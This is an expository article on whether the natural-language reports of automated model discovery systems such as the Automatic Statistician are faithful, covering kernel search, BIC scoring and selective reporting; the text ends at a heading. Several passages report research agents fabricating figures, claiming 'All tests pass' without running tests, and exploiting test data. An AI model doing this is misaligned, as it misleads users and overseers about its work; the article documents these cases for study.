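# Faithfulness of natural-language reports generated by automated model discovery systems

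## What these systems report and what it means for a report to be faithful

A model discovery system is software that searches a space of statistical or machine-learning models, selects one by a score, and reports on it. The user supplies a dataset and gets back a fitted model and a report, which uses text, numbers and figures to describe the result and how the system produced it. Many users read only the report. A report is faithful when its statements match the fitted model and the record of what the system ran, even if the model is wrong about the world.

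Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, listed the parts that such a system needs for regression, the task of learning a curve from data: a language of models broad enough for real data, a search procedure, a way of scoring models that weighs fit against complexity, and a procedure that turns the selected model into text and figures. Later systems implement these parts very differently, but the order of work (space, search, score, selected model, report) has hardly changed. Steinruecken, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *The Automatic Statistician*, describe one more component, a "report curator" that selects which results go into the final report. A search may fit hundreds of models, and the report omits nearly all of them. This is usually fine, but it is a problem when the reader needs to know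 about the omitted models.

Three families of system follow this pattern. Kernel search, used by the Automatic Statistician, builds a model of a curve from a few standard pieces and attaches a fixed phrase to each piece. AutoML (automated machine learning) systems, such as Auto-WEKA and Auto-sklearn, search over prediction pipelines, which are combinations of data preparation, learning algorithm and settings. The newest family is agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling a tool such as a code interpreter, reading the output and choosing the next step. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write and run code, carry out experiments, and present the results in documents that look like finished research. An agent composes its report freely instead of using templates a programmer wrote in advance, so it has far more opportunity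 to make claims that nothing in its analysis supports.

### How a system fits and scores a model

Suppose a retailer has 120 monthly sales figures, from January 2016 to December 2025. A kernel search system would model them with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which the curve's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify the process completely. Modellers commonly set the mean to zero, so the kernel alone determines the process.

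The kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns how strongly the model links the curve's values at those inputs. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, describe it as encoding assumptions about the unknown function. A squared exponential kernel links nearby months more strongly than distant ones, which gives smooth curves. A periodic kernel with a period of one year links January 2018 to January 2024 as strongly as to January 2019. Adding two kernels amounts to adding two independent curves, and multiplying a periodic kernel by a linear one gives a cycle whose amplitude changes linearly. The component kernels keep their meaning when combined, so a program can describe a long kernel in words piece by piece.

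To choose among kernels the system needs a score. The marginal likelihood of a model is the probability that the model would generate the observed data if one first drew its parameters at random from the prior, the distribution that the model gives them before any data arrive:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | M, w) p(w | M) dw

Here D is the data, M the model and w its parameters. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, explain why this quantity favours simple models without any added penalty. A model's probabilities over all possible datasets must sum to one, so a model that could have produced many different datasets can assign only a little probability to each. They compare a straight line with a single weight to a polynomial with a hundred. Both can match data that lie on a line, but the polynomial spreads its probability over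 many other curves, so the line has a much higher marginal likelihood. For a Gaussian process the integral has a closed form. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, interprets its logarithm as a data-fit term plus a complexity penalty.

A kernel also has parameters of its own, such as the length of the cycle, and a system that tunes these to the data gains some fit for free. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) charges for them:

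BIC(M) = −2 log p(D | M) + |M| log n

where |M| is the number of kernel parameters and n the number of data points. Lower is better. Suppose the retailer's system fits its candidates to the 108 months up to December 2024, so that log n is 4.68. Model A, a linear trend plus a yearly cycle with changing swings plus noise, has 7 parameters and a log marginal likelihood of −412.0. Its BIC is 824.0 + 7 × 4.68, or 856.8. Model B has an extra smooth component, 9 parameters and a log marginal likelihood of −408.5, which is the better of the two. Its BIC is 817.0 + 9 × 4.68, or 859.1, and the system selects A.

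The model with the best such score may not be the best forecaster. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas forecasting depends on how well the model predicts new points after learning from the data. In their experiments with neural network architectures, a higher marginal likelihood could even accompany worse predictions. A report can therefore be faithful about which model scored best and still describe a model that forecasts badly.

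A more direct test uses data that the model has not seen. Training data set the model's parameters, and validation data are used to choose among trained models. Test data are set aside until the choice is final, then used to estimate how well the selected model will do on new cases. If a system scores forty models on the test data and keeps the best, part of the winner's lead is luck with those cases, and its score will overestimate how well it does on others. Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, a study of integrity violations by research agents, call this test-case exploitation, in which evaluation data shape the method through training, selection, tuning or repeated adaptation to test results, and the test stops measuring how well the method generalises.

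### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

The term faithfulness comes from work on explaining machine-learning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the program reached its prediction. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge acts on it. Researchers still use this definition of faithfulness. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes it in one of its instructions to a language model, and warns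 the model not to include anything that misrepresents the true reasoning or leave out anything that was causally important to the answer.

When a language model explains its own answer, the true cause of the answer is hard to identify. Many models write out steps before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, but the computation that produces the answer happens inside the network. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where the written explanation does not match that computation. In one, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found features that work like a lookup table alongside features that calculate. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits, as in school. The description was coherent, and researchers could find the mismatch only by examining the network's internals.

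A sentence such as "the selected model includes a yearly cycle" refers to something outside the language model that wrote it. Code, fitted parameters and outputs often exist as files that anyone with access can open. There is often also a run log, which stores the code, commands, outputs and intermediate results from one run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, explain that a log of tool calls is good evidence because the software around the agent records each call as it happens, whereas the agent writes both its plan and its final report. A results file that the agent produced is weaker evidence because the agent can type numbers into it by hand. Siow and colleagues count handwritten logs passed off as computed ones among fabricated results.

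Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement to evaluate faithfulness, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation. This advice applies much less to reports, since a person who compares a sentence with a log entry is reading a record rather than guessing at a hidden process. It still applies to someone who has only the report, because that person can judge only its plausibility. It also applies to sentences about motive. If an agent writes that it preferred one model because it was easier to interpret, a reader can use the log to check which model it picked and when, but the stated motive is a claim about the agent's own reasoning and raises the difficulties that Barez and colleagues describe.

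Faithfulness is also different from correctness. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this distinction for news summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A summary can be faithful to the article, true of the world, both or neither. One system's summary correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016, although the article never gave the year. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they are true and improve the summary. That would be hard to defend in a report on a data analysis, because readers treat an accuracy figure as the result of a test, and a figure that no test produced is not evidence even if it happens to be right.

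A report can also be faithful when the work it describes is poor. Alfaqeeh and colleagues stress that tracing a number to the recorded files shows that the files support it, but not whether the experiment was any good. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about software in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, where they note that an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately or misreport a successful one.

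### Four kinds of claim, and omission

Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness to be measured in degrees rather than as yes or no. Reports suit this approach because one can check each claim separately. Suppose the retailer's system selects model A and produces the following report.

1. The selected model combines a linear upward trend, a yearly cycle whose swings grow over time, and random noise.
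2. The trend and the cycle together explain 93.4% of the variation in monthly sales.
3. The system fitted all candidate models to the months up to December 2024 and kept the 2025 figures for a final test.
4. Months with a price promotion had higher sales than the model predicts (p = 0.03).
5. Price promotions therefore raise the retailer's sales.

All five are plausible. Someone with only the text in hand has no particular reason to doubt one of them more than another.

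The description of the trend and the cycle is a model claim, a statement about the structure or behaviour of the fitted model, so it should be checked against that model. The kernel of model A is linear + periodic × linear + noise. That expression alone supports a cycle whose swings change steadily in size. Whether the swings grow or shrink, and whether the trend points up or down, depends on the fitted curve, so a checker has to look at both the kernel and the curve. If both agree with the description, it is faithful, even if the retailer's sales collapse the following year.

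The 93.4% is a numerical claim, which a checker tests by comparing it with a recorded output or recomputing it. The claim is false here because the results file lists 93.4% for model B and 91.8% for model A. A program that only searched the files for the number would accept the sentence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call this misattribution and distinguish it from fabrication, where no run produced the number. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents a real case of fabrication. An agent had removed half the connections from a small neural network and reported an energy use of about 596 picojoules. Its results file gave 1191.4, the same as before the removal. The agent had halved the figure in the text, based on an assumption about how the hardware would behave, and no code had computed the reported value.

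The sentence about the 2025 figures is a procedure claim, which is a claim about what the system did. Claims about how many alternatives a system tried are also procedure claims. To check the sentence, a checker consults the run log to see which months each fitting command loaded and whether any command read the 2025 figures before the selection, so the order of the entries matters. A missing entry can be enough to show that a report is unfaithful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a coding agent that reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched through the test files but never run them. In the retailer example, we assume that the log confirms the sentence.

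A p-value is the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. For the promotion result, the model assumes that promotions make no difference, so a p-value of 0.03 means that a gap at least this large would occur 3 times in 100 under that assumption. The sentence about promotions is faithful as a numerical claim, because the log contains the test and its p-value is 0.03. But the log also contains nineteen other tests, of factors such as rainfall, school holidays and fuel prices, all with p-values above 0.05. If none of the twenty factors had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, rather than the 3% a reader would assume from the promotion result alone.

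This example shows omission, which means leaving out something about the work that a reader needs to interpret the result. More specifically, it is selective reporting, which means running several analyses and reporting only those with favourable results without saying so. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) sets out the American Statistical Association's principles, one of which asks researchers to disclose the number of hypotheses they explored, all their decisions about data collection, all the analyses they conducted and all the p-values they computed.

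Deciding how much omission is too much is harder than checking claims, because the report itself lists the claims to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to, and they note that a report that included every action would be as long as the log. A program can compute this measure, but it gives a skipped file listing the same weight as a skipped significance test, so it does not identify the nineteen tests that matter to the retailer. To find those, someone has to go through the log and decide whether each entry would change how a reader interprets the result.

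The last sentence is a conclusion claim, a statement about the data's source or the world that someone infers from claims of the other kinds. No file from the run can settle it, but a checker can still assess whether the inference is sound. In their audit rubric, Siow and colleagues ask whether each causal explanation rests on an experiment that isolates the cause. This one does not, and the retailer may schedule promotions for months when it expects customers anyway. Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond the records, and the latter can still be true. If the retailer later assigned promotions to months at random and sales rose in those months, the conclusion would turn out correct, but the report would still contain a wrong percentage and omit nineteen tests.

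## The Automatic Statistician: sentences generated from the fitted model

The retailer's report went wrong partly because nothing tied its sentences to model A. In the Automatic Statistician, a project by researchers at Cambridge and MIT, a program computes each sentence from the kernel that the search selected. Programmers wrote the phrases before any user's data arrived, and fixed rules choose among them and fill in the numbers. Such a system is very unlikely to print a percentage from a rival model. It can still print words too strong or too vague, because someone had to decide in advance which words suit which kernel.

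*Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) automated the choice of kernel but left people to interpret plots of the fitted components. A year later, Lloyd and colleagues added sentences generated from the fitted model. They call their system Automatic Bayesian Covariance Discovery, or ABCD ("covariance function" is another name for a kernel). The Automatic Statistician project has published source code to run it.

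### Searching for a kernel

ABCD has five base kernels. Under the white noise (WN) kernel, values at different inputs are uncorrelated. The constant (C), linear (LIN), squared exponential (SE) and periodic (PER) kernels give constant functions, straight lines, smooth curves and repeating curves, respectively. The search adds and multiplies these kernels. For example, SE + LIN gives a curve that varies smoothly around a straight trend, and SE × PER gives a cycle whose shape changes gradually with each repetition.

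Many real series change character at some date, so ABCD also has a changepoint operator, CP(k₁, k₂), which hands over from one kernel to another. It uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls from one to zero:

σ(x) = ½ (1 + tanh((ℓ − x) / s))

Here ℓ is the location of the change and s sets how gradual it is. The operator multiplies a curve from k₁ by σ(x) and a curve from k₂ by 1 − σ(x), then adds them. A related operator, the changewindow, uses a product of two sigmoids to switch a pattern on or off for a limited stretch. Duvenaud and colleagues had neither operator when they modelled solar irradiance, the strength of sunlight reaching the Earth, from 1610 to 2011. The record is nearly flat between 1645 and 1715, and none of their kernels could represent that compactly. Their model still captured the solar cycle, and its wide error bands reflected uncertainty about the long term.

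The search is greedy, so each round builds only on the best candidate from the previous one. It starts from WN alone, a model in which the data are pure noise. In each round, the system generates every kernel that one small change can produce: adding a base kernel to some part of the expression, multiplying a part by a base kernel, swapping one base kernel for another, or inserting a changepoint or changewindow. A few other moves delete parts, though Lloyd and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous justification for these. The system tunes each candidate's parameters from ten random starting points and scores the candidate by the BIC.

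Duvenaud and colleagues used SE, PER, LIN and the rational quadratic (RQ), a smooth kernel that mixes several scales of variation, as their four base kernels. Their rules for adding, multiplying and swapping kernels generate 30 proposals even from a small expression like SE + PER, or 22 different expressions once duplicates are removed. The search keeps only one of these at the end of the round.

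Their best-known test used the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa, Hawaii. The search began with a locally smooth curve that extrapolated badly, then added a periodic component. By the third round it had a kernel that extrapolated reasonably well. The final model had a long-term trend, a yearly cycle and medium-term deviations, the same components Rasmussen and Williams had chosen by hand for these data.

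Tuning can go wrong even when the expression is right. Duvenaud and colleagues warn that whole multiples of the true period are often local optima, which are parameter values that no small adjustment improves. A curve that repeats every year also repeats every two years, so the optimiser may stop at a two-year period. ABCD would then report a period of 2.0 years, which is faithful to the fitted model but misleading about the data.

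### From kernel to sentences

ABCD's search can return a long, nested kernel expression. Because a sum of kernels corresponds to a sum of independent curves, ABCD can describe the expression one curve at a time.

The separation survives fitting. Write y for the data and Kᵢ for the table of kernel i's values at every pair of observed inputs. With all the components counted, noise included, the best estimate of component i is

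f̂ᵢ = Kᵢ (K₁ + K₂ + … + Kₘ)⁻¹ y

These estimates add up to the estimate for the whole model, so ABCD can plot each component separately and calculate how much it contributes.

Each factor in a product changes the curve in a consistent way. Multiplying by SE weakens the links between distant points, so a pattern that held everywhere holds only locally. Multiplying by LIN, as in the retailer's model A, makes the size of the swings change linearly. Multiplying by σ makes the curve fade out before or after some date. Each factor can therefore have standard wording. Lloyd and colleagues give most kernels two phrases, a noun for when the kernel leads the description and a modifier for when it follows.

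| Kernel | As the noun | As a modifier |
|---|---|---|
| PER | periodic function | modulated by a periodic function |
| WN | uncorrelated noise | none |
| SE | smooth function | whose shape changes smoothly |
| C | constant | none |
| LIN | linear function | with linearly varying amplitude |
| Several LIN | polynomial | with polynomially varying amplitude |
| σ | none | which applies until, or from, a given date |

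Their worked example is a kernel that contains every base kernel:

SE × (WN × LIN + CP(C, PER))

The program starts by writing the changepoint as a sum. Here σ̄ stands for the sigmoid factor that switches a curve on after the change:

SE × (WN × LIN + C × σ + PER × σ̄)

It then multiplies out the brackets, which leaves a sum of products:

SE × WN × LIN + SE × C × σ + SE × PER × σ̄

Next it simplifies. WN is zero between any two different inputs, and multiplying zero by SE still gives zero, so SE × WN is white noise again with a different variance. Multiplying by C changes only the parameters of the other kernel, so SE × C becomes SE. Two SE factors in the same product would also merge into one. The result is

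WN × LIN + SE × σ + SE × PER × σ̄

The program then picks a head noun for each product. If PER is present, the head noun is "periodic function". Otherwise it comes from WN ("uncorrelated noise"), SE ("smooth function") or C, and from LIN only when none of these is present. The remaining factors become modifiers, with a few changes for readability. For example, the program puts "approximately" before "periodic function" instead of using a longer phrase for SE.

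Suppose that SE has a lengthscale of 5 years (the distance over which the curve changes noticeably), that the cycle has a period of 2 years, and that the changepoint falls in 1950. The three descriptions are then:

- Uncorrelated noise with linearly increasing amplitude.
- A smooth function with a lengthscale of 5 years, which applies until 1950.
- An approximately periodic function with a period of 2 years, which applies from 1950.

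The kernel expression alone doesn't determine whether a report should say "increasing". The LIN kernel is σ²(x − ℓ)(x′ − ℓ), where σ² is now a variance, so the typical size of the swings at x is σ|x − ℓ|. This grows in both directions away from ℓ, so whether a reader sees growth or decline depends on where ℓ falls relative to the data. ABCD's solar report handles this well by describing one noise component as having a standard deviation that increases linearly away from 1837, a date inside the record.

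In the last step, ABCD orders the components. It starts with the one that most reduces the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the model's prediction errors, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining component reduces it most. It measures the error by ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten blocks and predicting each block from the other nine. The order is meant to put the most interesting features first, and Lloyd and colleagues call it a heuristic.

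### Choosing kernels that words can describe

Lloyd and colleagues dropped the RQ kernel to make the models easier to describe in text. An RQ kernel is equivalent to a mixture of infinitely many SE kernels with different lengthscales. On the Mauna Loa data, the earlier system had produced a component with an RQ factor that captured both a medium-term trend and short-term variation, and no short phrase describes both. ABCD instead finds two components with different lengthscales and describes each in its own sentence. RQ would also have complicated the simplification step, because the product of two RQ kernels is not another RQ kernel.

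They also removed constants hidden inside other kernels. The usual periodic kernel is always positive, which means that it contains a constant, and so did the linear kernel in the earlier system. With the constants left in, a product that should need one description expands into four:

(PER + C) × (LIN + C) = C + PER + LIN + PER × LIN

The hidden constants also make the individual fitted components more uncertain. Suppose the trend and the yearly cycle in a series of passenger counts each include an unknown constant. Raising one by 50 and lowering the other by 50 leaves the sum unchanged, so the data cannot determine either constant. The plots then show wide error bands around both components even where their total has little uncertainty. Subtracting the constants from PER and LIN removes the problem.

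Lloyd and colleagues report that the old and new languages can express a similar range of models and have nearly identical predictive accuracy. Making the reports shorter, however, did reduce forecast accuracy. The BIC penalizes parameters in the expression as the search writes it, so a nested expression can receive a small penalty but produce a long report. For instance, (SE + PER) × (LIN + SE) has four base kernels but expands into four products, each of which gets its own description. Lloyd and colleagues therefore made a second version that multiplies out the brackets during the search, so that the BIC penalizes every term the reader will see. They call this version ABCD-interpretability and the unrestricted one ABCD-accuracy.

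They compared the accuracy and interpretability versions with seven other methods on 13 time series. Each method learned from the first 90% of a series and predicted the rest. Its score was its root mean squared error divided by the lowest error any method achieved on that series, so the best possible score was 1.00. The median score was 1.07 for the accuracy version and 1.45 for the interpretability version. The next best method, based on spectral kernels, had a median of 1.54, and linear regression came last with 3.19.

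The scores behind these medians vary a good deal between series. The accuracy version beat the interpretability version on seven of the thirteen series, lost on five and tied on one. It scored 1.14 against 2.10 on the airline series discussed below, but 2.98 against 1.00 on a series of call-centre volumes with a large jump. On one series, plain linear regression beat every other method.

One of the rivals, a program called Eureqa, searches for an equation that fits the data. The equation is an exact description of the model, so it needs no translation into words. For the solar record, though, Eureqa found a constant of 1361 plus a product of two sine terms, which missed both the solar cycle and the flat stretch. ABCD uses kernels, which describe how a curve tends to behave without fixing its formula, so it can represent patterns that have no neat equation. It therefore needs a verbal description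 to explain the model to readers.

### The solar and airline reports

According to the summary that opens the generated solar report, the search found eight additive components. The first four explain 92.3% of the variation and the first six explain 99.7%. The first four are a constant, a second constant that applies from 1643 until 1716, and two functions that apply outside those years, one smooth and one approximately periodic with a period of 10.8 years.

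The flat stretch is the Maunder minimum, a time when sunspots were extremely rare, and the cycle is the familiar solar cycle of about 11 years. Neither name appears in the descriptions because ABCD has only dates and measurements, so the reader has to recognise the Maunder minimum.

Each component then has its own paragraph. The one on the cycle gives its period as 10.8 years. It describes the shape as changing smoothly across periods, with a typical lengthscale of 36.9 years, and as resembling a sinusoid within each period. The component accounts for 71.5% of the variance left by the earlier components and reduces the cross-validated error by 16.82%, from 0.18 to 0.15.

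In their caption for this paragraph, Lloyd and colleagues place the Maunder minimum in the 16th century. It fell in the 17th and early 18th centuries, as they write correctly elsewhere in the paper. The generated text says that the cycle stopped in 1643 and resumed in 1716. The program got these dates right because its templates take them from fitted parameters, which prevents this kind of slip.

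The airline report covers monthly totals of international passengers from 1949 to 1960. The selected kernel is LIN + SE × PER × LIN + SE + WN × LIN, and the report describes its four terms in that order.

| Component | Total variance explained | Share of remaining variance explained | Cross-validated MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly increasing function | 85.4% | 85.4% | 34.03 |
| Approximately periodic, 1.0 years, linearly increasing amplitude | 98.5% | 89.9% | 12.44 |
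| Smooth function | 99.8% | 85.1% | 9.10 |
| Uncorrelated noise, linearly increasing standard deviation | 100.0% | 100.0% | 9.10 |

The 89.9% figure is faithful, as a reader can check. The trend leaves 100 − 85.4 = 14.6 points of variance unexplained, and the cycle explains 98.5 − 85.4 = 13.1 of them. Dividing 13.1 by 14.6 gives 89.7%. The small difference comes from rounding, since the inputs have one decimal place and unrounded values consistent with them give anything from about 89.3% to 90.1%.

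A reader who skims could also easily mistake 89.9% for the share of all variation in passenger numbers that the yearly cycle explains. The cycle raises the total explained by only about 13 points. The totals before and after, which the generated paragraph includes, help prevent this mistake.

The trend's error reduction should also be read with care, because almost any sensible model would achieve most of it. The report's table lists a fall of 87.9%, from 280.30 to 34.03. The starting value is the error of a forecast that predicts zero passengers every month, so it equals the average of the series, in thousands of passengers.

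### Where the guarantee stops

The Automatic Statistician generates every description from the selected kernel by fixed rules and calculates every figure from the fitted model, without a language model that could invent claims. Assuming the code has no bugs, most numerical claims and the bare list of components should therefore be correct by construction. However, this does not guarantee that readers will understand a phrase to mean what the kernel means mathematically.

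Take "approximately periodic", the phrase for SE × PER. After exactly one period p, the periodic kernel is back at its maximum, so the only thing that weakens the link between a point on the curve and the corresponding point one cycle later is the SE factor. Under the model, before it sees any data, the correlation between the two points is

exp(−p² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the SE lengthscale. In the worked example above, ℓ was 5 years and p was 2 years, which gives 0.92. Successive cycles would look much alike, and the phrase is fair. With a period of 5 years the correlation falls to 0.61. With a period of 10 years it is 0.14, and the height of the curve at one moment is nearly useless, taken alone, for guessing its height a cycle later. A high would still tend to give way to a low half a period on, but few people would call the result periodic, even approximately. The kernel expression is the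 same in all three cases, and so is the phrase.

The solar report is far from having this problem. With a period of 10.8 years and a lengthscale of 36.9 years, the correlation is 0.96 after one cycle and 0.34 after five. The detailed paragraph gives both numbers, so a reader can calculate these correlations, but the one-line summary gives only the period.

ABCD adapts some of its wording to the parameters. Lloyd and colleagues give "a rapidly varying smooth function" as a description that depends on the lengthscale, and the airline paragraph describes the cycle's shape as varying "very smoothly", where the solar paragraph uses "smoothly" and a number. But the airline paragraph gives no lengthscale for the change between cycles, so readers cannot calculate the correlation after one period. The published rules attach "approximately" to the SE factor whatever the ratio of ℓ to p. A simple remedy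 would be to print the correlation after one period next to the phrase, or to use different words when it drops below some value.

Dates raise a similar difficulty. The sigmoid behind "until 1643" falls gradually, and its width s is also fitted. At a distance s past the changepoint, the component still has about 12% of its full size. A single year would describe the change well if s were a few months, but poorly if s were fifteen years. The solar text gives only the year, without the width or a margin of error.

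Another report that ABCD generated on the same solar record suggests that those dates are not firm. It lists nine components instead of eight. The flat stretch runs from 1644 to 1713, a separate constant covers the next six years, and the cycle resumes in 1719. The period is again 10.8 years, but the lengthscale across cycles is 33.2 years instead of 36.9. Both reports may be faithful to their own models, but a reader of only one would have no reason to suspect that the end of the quiet period could move by several years.

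In the airline table, the noise component explains 100.0% of the remaining variance, where "explains" means only that the component absorbed whatever was left. The figure is exact but uninformative, because it follows from the formula for f̂ᵢ given earlier. When noise is one of the components, adding up all the estimates multiplies the full kernel table by its own inverse, which leaves y, the data. Total variance explained therefore reaches 100% at the last component for every dataset, however bad the model. The solar report also ends on 100.0%.

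Each paragraph of an ABCD report also gives the change in cross-validated error, apparently to address this risk. For the airline noise, the change is 0.00%. A note under the table states that the system fitted the model to all the data before calculating the errors, so they are not a reliable estimate of performance on new data. This is a useful procedure claim, and it appears however good or bad the result is, because a programmer put it in the template.

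Some sentences in the template also interpret the numbers. Both summaries state how many components it takes before the cross-validated error stops falling by more than 0.1%. Both then say that the remaining components may reflect very short-term trends or uncorrelated noise, or be "artefacts of the model or search procedure". The paragraph on any component that explains variance without improving the error includes a close variant of this explanation.

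These are conclusion claims triggered by a threshold, and the program does not test which explanation applies. For example, the paragraph on the airline noise component begins by describing the component as uncorrelated noise, based on the WN factor in the kernel, but ends with the stock list, which gives noise as one of three possible explanations. A rule that checked the kernel would have dropped the other two. It could also have explained that the error did not change because white noise is uncorrelated between months, so noise in the months used to fit the model cannot help predict other months.

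The same sentence fits less well in the nine-component solar report, where ABCD attaches it to the constant that applies from 1713 until 1719. A constant level over six years is not noise, and it is hardly a very short-term pattern in a record with one value per year. It could well be an artefact of the search, which had placed changepoints in 1713 and 1719 and had to fill the interval between them. One could test this by rerunning the search from other starting points and checking whether the constant reappears.

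The way ABCD splits the data also affects which components fall below the threshold. The solar record has 402 yearly values, and the cross-validation uses ten contiguous blocks, each about 40 years long. In the nine-component report, the fifth component is a smooth function with a lengthscale of 1.2 years. It explains 71.4% of the remaining variance but reduces the error by only 0.41%. A real pattern that lasts a year or two would produce roughly this result, because it can improve predictions only near the edges of a 40-year gap. A slightly shorter-lived pattern would miss the 0.1% threshold and get the sentence about noise and artefacts, even if it were physically real and useful for predicting next year. That sentence would not be false, since it lists short-term trends among its explanations, but the reader could not tell from it which explanation applies.

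The product rule produces the phrase "modulated by a periodic function", which describes the correlations correctly but suggests a mechanism that the model does not contain. Lloyd and colleagues justify the phrase by showing that the product of two independent curves has the product of their kernels as its covariance. However, the product of two Gaussian curves is generally not Gaussian, while ABCD's model always is. This will not matter to most users, but it would matter to someone who wanted to simulate data from the description.

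The templates affect how well the words match the selected kernel, but they have no bearing on whether the kernel matches the process behind the data. The summary describes the search as identifying components "in the data", though strictly they are components of a model that scored well on the data. The system does run some checks on whether the model suits the data, and Ghahramani's 2015 talk *The Automatic Statistician: an AI for Data Science* lists tests of the residuals among them. But a different kernel may fit about as well, and the report describes only the selected one.

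Duvenaud and colleagues tested the search on data generated from known kernels, using datasets of 300 points with several levels of added noise. At the lowest noise level, the search found all the relevant structure in all but one case. As the noise grew, it generally chose simpler kernels, which is a better error than adding false structure. In one case, however, it did add false structure. The true kernel was SE + RQ, two smooth components with no cycle. The search chose plain SE at lower and higher noise levels, but returned SE × PER when signal and noise were equally strong. ABCD's rules describe SE × PER as "an approximately periodic function" and state its period. That description is correct for the fitted model, but the source of the data had no cycle.

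## When several models fit: what a report of one model leaves out

Steinruecken and colleagues explain that ABCD's search ends with a list of kernel expressions and their scores, but the report describes only the best-scoring one. The second-best expression may have a different structure and score almost as well. In that case, a report can describe the selected kernel with complete accuracy and still mislead readers, who will take the structure it names as settled.

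### How much probability a rival keeps

The BIC gives a rough idea of how serious this omission is. It approximates −2 times the logarithm of a model's full marginal likelihood, which averages over the kernel's parameters as well as over curves. So exp(−BIC/2) is roughly the probability of the data under the model, and Bayes' rule gives

p(rival | D) / p(winner | D) ≈ [p(rival) / p(winner)] × exp(−ΔBIC / 2)

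where ΔBIC is the rival's BIC minus the winner's. Suppose there are only two candidates and they were equally probable before the data arrived, so that the first factor is 1. If ΔBIC is 2, the odds are exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the rival keeps 0.37 / 1.37 of the probability, about 27%. With a gap of 6 it would keep about 5%, and with a gap of 10 less than 1%.

In the retailer example, model A beat model B by 2.36 points, so B keeps about 23%. The report described A correctly and never mentioned B, which has an extra smooth component and had almost one chance in four of being the better description. With more rivals the winner's share falls quickly. Ten rivals, each 2 points behind, would leave the winner with 21%. (Expressions that simplify to the same kernel, such as SE × SE and SE, should count once.)

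These percentages are rough because the BIC leaves out terms that do not grow with the number of observations, and those terms can multiply the odds by a constant. If the rival's true odds in the two-candidate case were three times higher or lower, its share would be 52% or 11%. Kim and Teh (2018), in *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician*, suggest more accurate estimates as future work. Their BIC has the opposite sign and half the scale, so a gap of 1 in their paper corresponds to a gap of 2 here.

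When a second model fits almost as well, only some of the sentences in a report become doubtful. Models A and B both contain a trend and a yearly cycle, so the choice between them hardly affects what a report should say about the trend or the cycle. It does affect whether the report's list of components is complete.

### How often the search recovers the true structure

The synthetic-data test by Duvenaud and colleagues, which produced the false cycle described earlier, used seven known kernels at three noise levels. When signal and noise were equally strong, three of the seven selected kernels had a periodic component, and two of those cycles were real. When the noise was ten times as strong as the signal, the search missed both real cycles, and on two datasets it found no model better than pure noise.

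Even at the lowest noise level, one selected kernel had linear factors that the true kernel lacked. Duvenaud and colleagues explain that a curve drawn from an SE kernel with a long lengthscale sometimes looks nearly straight. Both structures then fit, but ABCD would describe them in different words. The published results include only one selected kernel for each combination of true kernel and noise level, too few to estimate how often a report would name the wrong structure.

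The search method also adds uncertainty. Steinruecken and colleagues acknowledge that greedy search may miss a better kernel in a branch it never expanded, but they accept this if the system finds a good interpretable model in reasonable time. That standard suits forecasting better than it suits a report that names components. Saad, Patton and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery*, compared greedy search with two sampling methods on eight time series. On two of them, the greedy forecasts varied widely between runs because of the random restarts used in tuning, so a user who ran such a system twice could get two different reports.

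Kim and Teh's version of the search is less greedy. Computing an exact marginal likelihood takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so they calculate lower and upper bounds that are faster to compute. Each kernel then has an interval of possible BIC values. In each round, the search expands the kernels whose intervals overlap with the leading kernel's, up to a fixed number. At the end, it returns a single kernel.

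On the solar data it returned the kernel that the older search had ranked second, and on the Mauna Loa data the one ranked third. Kim and Teh describe both scores as very close to the top. Their intervals reflect the error in approximating each score, not the uncertainty that a reader of the report cares about. If the computer could calculate every score exactly, the intervals would shrink to zero width, but two kernels with scores 2 points apart would still be close rivals.

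The kernel Kim and Teh found for hourly sea levels at Dover multiplies five base kernels. They judge that two of these, one linear and one periodic, have almost no effect on the shape of the curve, but ABCD's translation rules would still give each a modifier.

### Reporting the probability of a component

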